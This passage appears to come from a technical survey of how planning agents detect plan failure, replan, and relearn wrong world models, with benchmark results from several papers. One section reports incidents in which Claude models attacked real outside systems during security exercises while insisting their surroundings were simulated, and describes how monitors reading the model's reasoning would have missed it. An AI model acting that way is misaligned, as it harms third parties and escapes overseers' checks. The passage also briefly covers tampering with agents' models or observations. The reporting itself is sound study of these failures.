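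They then added disturbances, including sensor noise, sudden pushes and changes in gravity. On DMControl, the gate triggered planning on 45% of steps, up from 18%, without any change to its settings. It scored 586, about the same as the 577 of a fixed schedule that planned on half of all steps, and the two took similar time. Without disturbances, the gate took only 6.5 milliseconds per step, while the fixed schedule still took 14.4. A trigger can therefore be useful even when its exact timing adds nothing, because it raises the rate of planning when conditions get worse and lowers it again afterwards. The drift trigger in the pushing study also went off more often as the table became more slippery, but the extra plans came from a model that no longer fitted the table.

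## How do language-model agents check and revise their plans?

A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page, a file or the output of a program, then writes its next action and reads the result. Its state is that text, and its plan is often a list of subgoals, such as opening a sales report, setting the dates and reading the table.

Many of these agents use a language model as both their world model and their value function. They prompt it to predict what the page would look like after an action, then to judge how promising that page is. The same model may also have written the plan. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes using simulation to choose an action and to screen one that the agent has already proposed. A lookahead check would be a form of screening.

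The check needs a number to compare, and a language model's judgement is awkward to use as one. A probability of success is the easiest kind to use. If a plan has five steps that each work 95% of the time, it should succeed 77% of the time. After two steps have worked, the other three should succeed 86% of the time. A new estimate of 80% is then a shortfall of 6 points, even though it is higher than the original 77%. A score out of ten is harder to use, because there is no rule for how it should change when the plan goes well. Before it starts, the agent could ask the model to score the rest of the plan from each predicted page, and store those scores for later comparison.

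Drift is also hard to measure, because the amount of text that differs between two versions of a page doesn't show whether the difference matters. A hundred words of advertising can change without affecting the plan, but the plan may fail if the only change is the addition of "out of stock".

A model that judges its own simulations tends to repeat its mistakes in its judgments, which keeps the gap small, as with any planner and checker whose errors are correlated. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found that when a model scores a simulation it wrote itself, the simulation adds little information and mostly restates what the model already believed about each action. Simulations from another model did help. Those written by Qwen-27B raised the accuracy of the smaller Llama-8B by 5.0 percentage points.

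### WebATLAS: simulating from recorded pages

*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) simulates actions using pages the agent has already seen, instead of relying on a model to predict them. Before the agent gets any tasks, several simple agents explore the website. A language model turns their records into a map, where each entry gives a page, an action, the page that followed and a short summary of what changed. The model also records the site's rules, such as a date field that accepts only one format.

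When the agent gets a task, it does the following.

1. A planner splits the task into subgoals.
2. An actor proposes several possible next actions.
3. For each one, the agent looks up the page that followed when an explorer tried it. It repeats this for several steps to build a rollout. Where nobody has explored, the map returns a placeholder.
4. A critic scores each rollout for progress, risk and whether the agent could recover from a mistake.
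5. The agent takes the first action of the best rollout.
6. If the page it then sees differs too much from the one it expected, the planner revises the plan, using a summary of what the rollouts found.

The critic's score V falls when the steps are uncertain:

$$\tilde V = V\prod_{i=1}^{D}(1-U_i),$$

where D is the number of steps and $U_i$ is the uncertainty of step i. A two-step rollout with a score of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.2 at each step ends up with 6.4, so it loses to a rollout that scores 8 and has no uncertainty.

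The agent replans in response to drift rather than a value gap, so it can fail to notice that its prospects have worsened. Its map, like the delivery robot's, can also go out of date if the site changes after the exploration.

WebATLAS completed 63.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a benchmark that uses working copies of shopping, forum, map and software-development sites. The best earlier result was 53.9%, from Plan-and-Act, which needs extra training for each website. WebATLAS needs none. Cheng, Kumar and colleagues built it on an existing agent, AgentOccam, and tested several of the additions:

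| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| AgentOccam alone | 47.9% |
| With a map of raw pages | 44.8% |
| With a map of summarised pages | 57.4% |
| With a planner but no map | 50.9% |
| With summarised map, planner, lookahead and replanning | 63.0% |

The summaries made the largest clear difference. The last version, which added the planner, lookahead and replanning together, beat the one with only a summarised map by about nine tasks. The planner alone accounted for about five. That leaves perhaps four for lookahead and replanning combined, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

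### Imagine-then-Plan: choosing how far to look

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model as the world model. This model learns to predict the next observation by training on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. At each step, the agent chooses how many steps to imagine, K, which can be zero. For each imagined step, the agent chooses an action and the world model predicts the result. The agent then checks the imagined sequence for problems and chooses one real action.

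In the simpler version, a prompt asks the agent for K. In the trained version, a small added network predicts it. To get examples for this network, Liu and colleagues take each expert action $a^*$ and find the K that makes the agent most likely to choose it, after a penalty for each imagined step:

$$K = \arg\max_k\left[\log p(a^*\mid s,\hat\tau_k)-\lambda k\right].$$

Here s is the current state, $\hat\tau_k$ is the imagined sequence of k steps, and λ is the penalty per step. Suppose λ is 0.2 and two imagined steps raise the probability of the expert's action from 37% to 61%. The logarithm of the probability rises by 0.5, which is more than the total penalty of 0.4. If a third step raises the probability only to 64%, the logarithm rises by another 0.05, which is less than the added penalty of 0.2. These imagined sequences follow the expert's own actions, so they may reveal part of the answer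 and make looking ahead seem more useful than it is. A final stage of reinforcement learning then adjusts both K and the agent's actions according to how well the agent does, again with a penalty for each imagined step.

On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, agents built on the model Qwen3-8B had these success rates on 140 tests:

| Method | Agent without training | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
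| Basic agent | 19.3% | 70.7% |
| Best method with similar compute but no world model | 36.4% | 78.1% |
| Best other method using world modelling | 28.6% | 82.1% |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 41.4% | 88.6% |

Much of the improvement over the basic agents therefore came from using more compute. Among the untrained agents, the one with a world model beat the best method without one by only 5.0 points, or seven tasks, and its world model had been trained on ALFWorld. When Liu and colleagues replaced that world model with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without that training, the untrained agent did worse. This fits the finding that a simulation is useful when the model producing it has information the agent lacks.

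Without its final stage of reinforcement learning, the trained agent's success rate fell from 88.6% to 71.4%, about the same as that of the basic trained agent, which only imitated experts. The agent may have needed practice to use the simulations well, although reinforcement learning could also have improved its actions in general. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents with access to a world model hesitated, over-analysed and misread the simulated results, which gives some support to the first explanation.

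Success peaked with rollouts of three steps, and the facts in the predicted states became less accurate with each step. Letting the agent choose K worked better than any fixed K and used fewer tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). It also worked better than choosing K at random, but the random version used more tokens, so the two didn't look ahead by the same amount. A stricter test would use the values of K that the agent chose on a different task, like the borrowed schedules in the block-pushing study.

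The trained agent took a median of 14.2 seconds per decision, and imagining took more of that time than choosing actions. It kept no plan from one step to the next, so the experiments can't show when an agent should drop one.

### LWM-Planner: learning facts before searching

A language model may know roughly how a kitchen works but not where this particular kitchen keeps its mugs. LWM-Planner, which Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, presented at the 2026 AISTATS conference, collects such details as short written facts. One language model plays every part, in this order:

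1. After each attempt at a task, it reads the record and writes new facts that would have helped, such as "(0,2) is a hole".
2. It replays the attempt with each new fact added to the simulator's instructions. It keeps the fact only if the simulator's next-step predictions improve.
3. In the next attempt, it proposes up to four actions from the current state and simulates each. It repeats this from the predicted states until it is three steps ahead.
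4. It estimates the value of each final state and adds the predicted rewards along the way, with a small penalty for each step.
5. It takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and searches again.

A full search takes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulated steps, although the agent reuses answers where it can. Like Imagine-then-Plan, the agent stores no plan and has no trigger for replanning.

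The filter in item 2 is fairly weak because it relies on the model's own assessment and on the same attempt that produced the fact. Holt and colleagues also tested a stricter filter that compares predictions with the recorded rewards and observations. After an attempt that ended in a hole, the stricter filter accepted the true fact about the hole and rejected claims that the square was safe or the goal. The agent in the main experiments used the weaker filter, which could have accepted some of these false claims.

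The experiments include a version of ReAct, a standard agent that alternates reasoning and acting, with the facts but no search. This separates the two parts of the method. Agents had 300 steps to complete each of 134 ALFWorld tasks as many times as they could:

| Agent | Average total reward | Tasks completed at least once | Tokens in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5.0 | 100% | 36,000 |
| ReAct with facts | 8.5 | 98.5% | 74,000 |
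| LWM-Planner | 10.4 | 91.8% | 828,000 |

The facts raised the average reward by 3.5, and the search raised it by another 1.9 while using about eleven times as many tokens. LWM-Planner did well overall because it completed some tasks many times, but it never completed 11 tasks that plain ReAct completed. ReAct would be the better choice for someone who needs each task done once. Results on individual tasks varied widely, and each agent had only one run per task.

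In one test, an agent had to cross a frozen lake, a small grid where most squares off one safe path were hidden holes. Tree-of-Thought, a method that searches with a language model but doesn't learn facts, scored lower than random moves at every search depth from one to five, while its token use rose almost tenfold over that range. Searching deeper didn't help because, without facts, the simulator treated the holes as safe, much as the delivery robot's map showed the locked door as open.

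### Revising a disrupted trip

Unlike these experiments, *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of changing a plan once the agent knows it is broken. It uses travel plans in which a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable after the traveller has accepted the itinerary. The tests covered 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once. In 125 of the single-disruption cases, no valid trip remained, and the correct response was to report that.

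They chose three methods that change different amounts of the plan:

- **Full replanning** uses a language model to extract the traveller's requirements. A constraint solver then builds a new itinerary without looking at the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair** arranges the old itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks. It replaces the smallest part that contains the failure, and moves up to a larger part if that doesn't work. It uses no language model.
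- **Local editing** lets a language model add, replace or delete individual items, for a limited number of rounds.

They ran the two methods that need a language model with three different models. "Kept" is the share of the old itinerary that survived in successful repairs:

| Method | One disruption: success | Kept | Several: success | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning, Gemini | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
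| Full replanning, DeepSeek | 84.6% | 65% | 85.5% | 57% |
| Full replanning, Qwen | 91.0% | 65% | 84.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing, Gemini | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |
| Local editing, DeepSeek | 88.6% | 92% | 75.5% | 87% |
| Local editing, Qwen | 67.0% | 92% | 67.0% | 86% |

After a single disruption, full replanning with Gemini solved only one more case than hierarchical repair, but it made about 6.6 changes to the itinerary where repair made one. A traveller who has already told friends which hotel to meet at would prefer the repair. With several disruptions, full replanning with Gemini had the highest success rate.

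Local editing did best on one group of trips, those that lost both a flight and an attraction. With DeepSeek it fixed 46 of 50, compared with at most 44 for full replanning and 41 for repair, though differences this small could be due to chance. When both methods used DeepSeek, local editing also beat full replanning on single disruptions, because it recognised all 125 impossible trips while full replanning recognised only 85. An agent that can't tell when a goal is unreachable may keep revising a plan it should abandon.

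Changing less of a plan sometimes took more computation. With Gemini and several disruptions, local editing used about 68,000 tokens per case, while full replanning used about 1,600. Hierarchical repair usually took around two seconds, but 12 of the 200 cases reached the five-minute limit. Tewari's model of when to repair, replan or abandon allows for such differences because it treats computation and disruption to others separately.

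The amount of change may not be the only cause of these results, because the methods also differed in the options they could consider and the feedback they received. The full replanner had no instruction to keep any of the old trip, and might preserve more of it with one. All three methods also received a list of what had become unavailable, which an agent working alone would first have to discover.

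### A false assumption that survived the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The incidents show agents keeping a false assumption as evidence against it accumulated, though they were not tests of lookahead checks.

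One internal research model did test the assumption, spending a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, although most of the evidence indicated otherwise. It later recognised its mistake and stopped the attack. That may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the same record.

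Another model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' belief that their targets were part of the simulation, but it now considers that explanation too strong. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but usually still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting its belief that the surroundings were simulated would therefore not necessarily have changed its plan.

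The researchers also showed the results of Mythos 5's actions to fresh copies of the same model, one result at a time and without the earlier history. The copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. A checker that sees only the new evidence may therefore catch an error that the agent's own reasoning has led it into, even if both are the same model. The checker can lose this advantage if it also reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

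## What can an agent do when the world model itself is wrong?

An agent whose world model is wrong tends to repeat the same mistake in its next plan. Whether replanning helps depends on what has changed.

The easiest case is a change in the state of the world, such as a trolley left in the delivery robot's corridor. The robot's model of how it moves is still correct, so replanning works once the robot detects the trolley.

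Changed rules are harder to handle. Suppose cleaners polish the corridor floor, so the wheels slip and each step takes the robot only half a square. The robot is four squares from its goal and expects 20 − 4 = 16, but the trip will take eight steps and bring 12. A carpeted detour of six steps would bring 14, but the robot's model wrongly ranks it second. After one step the robot is half a square behind, so the gap is 0.5. By the end of the four-step plan the gap is only 2, still below a threshold of 4. A lower threshold wouldn't help much, because the robot would still assume full steps each time it replanned and would choose the same corridor.

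In the third case, the robot can't observe the change yet, as with the locked door round a corner. Triggers that rely on its observations won't go off, so it has to go and look or get the information from somewhere else.

The distinction between the first two cases depends on the model. If the model includes how slippery the floor is, and the robot can estimate this from its recent movements, then a polished floor is a change in state, and replanning can handle it.

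### The same planner on a slippery table

Zhang and colleagues also tested changed rules in their block-pushing study. They trained their ten models on a simulated table where the block moves only while the pusher pushes it, then ran the same models on tables where the block keeps sliding. For comparison, they gave the planner an exact simulation of each table in place of the learned model.

The first column shows how far the block travels in the ten steps after the pusher stops, on a table 512 pixels wide. The next four show how many of 64 tasks the planner solved, and the last shows how often the drift trigger went off when it had the chance:

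| Slide | Exact simulation, every step | Learned model, every step | Learned model, every four steps | Learned model, drift trigger | Drift trigger went off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (training) | 60 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 18.0 | 10% |
| 7.9 | 55 | 23.0 | 14.8 | 18.5 | 21% |
| 13.7 | 56 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 30% |
| 22.3 | 45 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 45% |
| 28.7 | 44 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 56% |

The two versions of the planner propose and score plans in the same way and look equally far ahead, so they differ only in their predictions. The version with the learned model already solved fewer tasks on the original table, so each version should be compared with its own result there. At the largest change shown, the version with exact simulation solved 73% as many tasks as it had on the original table, while the version with the learned model solved 12% as many. Most of the learned version's loss therefore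 came from its model.

Replanning more often made up for little of the performance lost when the world model was wrong. At the mildest change, where the block slid only about 3 pixels further than in training, replanning at every step still solved 8.2 more tasks than replanning every four steps. At the three larger changes, there was no clear difference between the two, partly because every schedule did so badly. The drift trigger responded to the change by raising the agent's replanning rate from 0.23 to 0.58 plans per step, but the agent's results stayed close to those of the fixed schedules.

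On five even more slippery tables, where the block slid between 38 and 130 pixels, planning with exact simulation began to fail too, solving 32, 16, 8, 3 and 27 tasks. Zhang and colleagues had designed the planner's candidate moves and horizon for a block that stops when the pusher does, and these no longer suited the task. An agent in this position needs a different way of searching as well as a better model. The unexpected rise to 27 on the most slippery table may have come from blocks sliding through their goals, because a task counts as solved the moment the block covers enough of its goal, but Zhang and colleagues didn't check this.

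The goals differed from table to table, and exact simulation had only one run on each, so small differences between rows mean little. But overall, a correct model would clearly have recovered most of the loss over the milder range.

### Deciding to relearn

An agent has to tell a wrong model from bad luck before it can decide whether it needs a new one. In *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control*, Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019) proposed a test based on the costs the agent incurs. The agent uses its model to calculate the average cost it should expect and how much that cost should vary by chance. If recent costs fall outside that range, the agent learns a new model.

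They worked this out for linear quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise. The cost of each step rises with the square of the distance from the target and the square of the control effort. The controller has no stored plan and instead follows a fixed rule that sets the action from the current state. The test runs as follows:

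1. The agent adds up its actual costs over the last N steps to get a total, J.
2. From the model, it works out the probability distribution that J should have.
3. It calculates a lower and an upper limit. If the model is right, J falls outside them with a probability of at most η, which the designer picks.
4. If J is outside the limits, the agent runs an experiment to learn a new model, then computes a new controller and new limits.

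The limits come from a Chernoff bound. For any positive number ξ, J is at least κ exactly when $e^{\xi J}$ is at least $e^{\xi\kappa}$. A positive quantity can reach c times its average with a probability of at most 1/c, so

$$P(J \ge \kappa) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\xi J}\right]}{e^{\xi\kappa}} .$$

Half of η goes to each limit. Setting the right-hand side to η/2 and solving for κ gives the upper one:

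$$\kappa^{+} = \min_{\xi>0}\;\frac{1}{\xi}\left(\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\xi J}\right] + \ln\frac{2}{\eta}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\xi J}\right] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(I-2\xi\,\Omega\Sigma)}} .$$

Every ξ for which the average exists gives a valid limit, and minimizing over ξ gives the tightest one. Ω contains the cost weights, and Σ describes how all the states in the window vary together. Σ matters because a robot that is off course at one step is usually still off course at the next, so its costs at different steps aren't independent.

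Suppose the delivery robot tries to stay in the middle of a corridor, with a penalty of 1 for being 10 centimetres off and 4 for being 20 centimetres off. Under its model, its deviations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and, to keep the arithmetic simple, independent. The total penalty over 200 steps should therefore be about 200. With η = 1%, the formula gives limits of 142 and 272.

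If a worn wheel raises the standard deviation to 12 centimetres, the average cost becomes 288, and about 70% of 200-step windows are above the limit. If it rises only to 11 centimetres, the average is 242, and about 11% of windows are above the limit. A cost that is too low also triggers relearning, so if a repair reduces the standard deviation to 8 centimetres, the average falls to 128 and the robot will probably relearn. A lookahead check would ignore this improvement, but a model that is too pessimistic can also lead to poor plans.

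### What the test assumes, and how it performed

Besides linear motion and normally distributed noise, the test assumes that the controller keeps the system stable and that the system has settled into its usual pattern of variation. If one of these assumptions fails, the cost can leave the limits even though the model hasn't changed. The η of 1% limits only how often the test raises a false alarm, not how often it misses a real change.

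Schlüter and colleagues simulated nearly four billion steps of randomly generated systems, with about 400,000 changes in how the systems behaved. Their test's false-alarm rate was below 0.01%, compared with the permitted 1%. Detection most often took about 200 steps, the length of the window, and small changes took longer. In a sample run with four changes, the test found each in 50 to 280 steps. A simpler test, based only on the average cost, took between 435 and 2,480 steps to find three of them and missed the fourth.

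They also tried the method on a real pendulum that a motor had to keep upright. The controller relearned its model only after the cost had been outside its limits for 10 seconds, so that a brief jolt wouldn't trigger an update. It started with a slightly wrong model and triggered relearning after 18 seconds. Its costs were about half as high after the update. The controller also detected the change when the researchers later attached a small weight to the pendulum.

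Tilting the base was harder to handle. The test detected the change easily, but a tilted pendulum needs a constant push to stay up, which the method's linear model cannot represent. Schlüter and colleagues would have had to adjust their approach before the controller could compute new limits. So besides detecting that its model is wrong, an agent needs a kind of model that can describe the new situation.

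The test has an advantage over a lookahead check because it compares against what really happened, whereas a lookahead check compares two predictions that may share an error. However, the test is slower, since the agent has to incur the higher costs for a while before it can notice them.

### What relearning costs

An agent usually performs worse for a time while it learns a new model. If a controller always responds to the same state in the same way, the effect of the state can't be separated from the effect of the action in the data it produces. To separate them, the controller has to add random variations to its actions, and these variations worsen its performance.

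von Rohr, Solowjow and Trimpe (2022), in *Improving the Performance of Robust Control through Event-Triggered Learning*, built this cost into the decision. Their agent starts with a cautious controller that keeps the system stable under almost any conditions the designer thinks possible. It experiments for a while, learns a more exact model, and switches to a controller that suits the conditions it has found. If costs leave their expected range, the agent goes back to the cautious controller and learns again.

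The agent is never certain of its model, so the test samples many models that fit the data, computes the limits for each, and picks from those limits according to a chosen level of confidence.

How long the agent should experiment depends on how long the new knowledge will stay useful. Suppose the delivery robot incurs a penalty of 3 per step when it drives cautiously and 4 per step when it experiments. After ten steps of experiments, it can drive with a penalty of 1 per step. If conditions stay the same for T steps, the total penalty is 40 + (T − 10) with experiments and 3T with cautious driving, so experimenting is better only if T is more than 15.

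In a simulated example where the agent could collect 5,000 data points before the next change, von Rohr and colleagues estimated that it should use 664 of them for learning. After 100 data points its model was still too uncertain, while after 2,500 its controller was close to the best possible but had too little time left to make up for the losses from the experiments.

In a larger simulation with several changes, the method's total cost was at most a third of what it would have been with the cautious controller. The test missed the last change because the new system happened to produce costs within the old limits. The agent avoided the high cost of another round of learning, but it also missed any reduction in cost that a better controller could have achieved. The missed change might matter more if the agent later used the same model for a different task.

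Von Rohr and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the method's expected cost is no higher than that of always being cautious. The proof requires changes to be far apart and costs to stay limited between a change and its detection. The second requirement doesn't hold if a change can make the system fail within a few steps.

### Updating the model at every step

An agent can also adjust its model continually, without waiting for a test to fail. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that plan from camera images. After each block of actions, the agent compares the features its model predicted with those it observed, makes one small adjustment to the last layers of its networks, and replans. It learns from its five most recent observations and returns to the original model at the start of each episode. On block-pushing tasks with shapes the model had never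 seen, this nearly doubled the success rate.

An agent that learns this way gets data only about actions it has chosen. Say the delivery robot's model wrongly predicts that a ramp is too steep. The robot never tries the ramp, so its predictions about the corridors it does use can become perfect while the error remains. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this by adding optimism. Their method, OpTTA, adjusts the model to reduce

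$$\text{prediction error} \;+\; \alpha \times \text{average predicted cost of the candidate plans},$$

where α sets the strength of the optimism. The second term makes the plans the agent is considering look better, as long as this doesn't conflict too much with recent observations. If the optimism turns out to be right, the agent reaches its goal. If it is wrong, the agent gets the observations it needs to correct the model.

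Averaged over eight altered settings, adapting the model's predictor for prediction alone raised success by 6.9 percentage points, and OpTTA raised it by 13.5. Some of the success rates, in percent, show how much this varied:

| Task and change | Original model | Adapted for prediction | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, distorted images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Push-T, new colours | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
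| Block pushing, new shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Maze, changed mass or damping | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| TwoRoom, distorted images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |

Both kinds of adaptation made the agent worse on TwoRoom, where they did slight harm even with undistorted images. Mete and colleagues don't know why. The average for new colours also obscures a failure, since success rose only from 16% to 18% when the block turned red. Wang and colleagues also had trouble with red blocks, and suspect that the model uses colour to tell the block from its target.

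Most of these changes affect what the agent sees, so they provide little evidence about changed rules. Only the maze tests altered how things move, and the original model already performed well on them. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could infer the new motion from the three camera frames it receives. If so, the model treats the maze's changed rules as a changed state.

Optimism could also make a lookahead check return values that are too high. Mete and colleagues found that OpTTA's model predicted more progress toward the goal from its chosen plans than the model trained only for prediction did. Trying the ramp is also harmless in a simulator, but a real robot might tip over.

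### Keeping what the model has learned

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested changed rules more directly in *JEPA-TTT*, using four simulated tasks with two changes each, such as rotating the direction of the agent's commands or delaying them. Their agent keeps its updated model from one episode to the next and learns from a store of everything it has observed since the change.

Over 500 episodes, the error in the model's predictions fell by 83% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model averaged 0.267 after the changes, and the adapted model reached 0.678. The second figure somewhat overstates performance because it uses the best of ten evaluations on each task. The adapted model's average over the whole period, including the early episodes when the agent had learned little, was 0.571. On six of the eight changes, its best score was close to that of a model trained on 3,000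 episodes recorded under the new rules.

The agent needed to keep its model updates from one episode to the next. With the same number of updates, an agent that reset its model after every episode reached 0.289 at best, while one that kept its model reached 0.729. A single episode apparently provides too few observations to learn new rules of this kind.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues changed the rules once in each test and never switched back, so the tests don't show how much the agent had forgotten about the old ones. A delivery robot that moves between carpet and polished floor all day could keep unlearning one while it adapts to the other. The method also doesn't update the agent's image encoder or reward predictor, so it isn't meant for changes in how things look or in what counts as success.

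An updated model can make a lookahead check much more useful. In the earlier example, each command moved the robot 4 metres instead of 2 towards a goal 10 metres ahead, and after one move the gap was only 2 metres. If the robot then corrects its model, a new rollout of the same four remaining moves ends 20 metres from the start. The gap grows to 10 metres, so the robot replans before it overshoots.

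For this to work, the robot has to compare the new rollout with the value it stored when it made the plan. If it recalculated the stored value with the corrected model too, the gap would shrink back to 2.

### Checks and fallbacks outside the model

An agent's model or observations may also be wrong because somebody has tampered with them. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) found in *When the World Lies* that a manipulated world model can pass ordinary tests on clean data and still redirect an agent's planning. In *TRAP* (2026), Duan, Zhang and Luo redirected planning by manipulating observations, without changing the model. A lookahead check that uses the same model or observations as the planner can't be trusted to detect the tampering.

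A second model can help if it makes different errors from the first. This is more likely if it is based on other data, another sensor or hand-written equations than if it relies on the planner's own training data, as the ensemble and the round-trip check tested on Wall both did. But if the second model is less accurate, many of the disagreements will come from its own mistakes.

Real outcomes are harder for a wrong model to distort. The robot can notice that it has moved only half a square without knowing why its wheels are slipping. But the agent sees outcomes only after it has acted, which is too late if the first mistake does serious damage. Where possible, an agent could start with a small, reversible step, such as driving one square onto the polished floor and measuring how far it gets.

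Cautious fallback actions give the agent something to do while it finds out more, but somebody has to choose them in advance. A slow route, for example, is no safer than a fast one if both cross the same broken bridge, and the cautious controller used by von Rohr and colleagues is reliable only under the conditions its designers expected.

The agent can also stop. Zhang and colleagues describe ContactGuard, a system that predicts the result of a robot's planned grasp shortly before the gripper closes and aborts the grasp if failure looks likely. Its predictions come from a world model, so it can miss failures that the model doesn't predict.

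Asking a person is most useful when the person can see something the agent can't. Suppose the rest of the delivery robot's plan is worth 16 if its model is right and −20 if it is wrong, because the robot would fall down some stairs. A slow, safe route is worth 8 either way. Asking tells the robot which option is better, but subtracts 3 from the value of whichever option it then takes. If the chance that the model is wrong is below about 11%, the robot should continue with its plan. Between 11% and about 63%, it should ask. Above that, it should take the slow route without asking, because the answer is unlikely to change its choice.

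None of the tests described so far gives the robot this probability directly. The probability depends on the false-alarm rate and on how often models go wrong. Suppose the rules change before one check in a thousand, and the test always detects the change. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an alarm means only a 9% chance that the model is wrong, and the robot should carry on. With a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 91%, and it should take the slow route.

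The agent also has to be able to stop safely. The heavy robot at full speed needs 10 squares to come to rest, and a balanced pendulum falls over as soon as its controller switches off. Agents like these need a fallback they can keep running until somebody answers.
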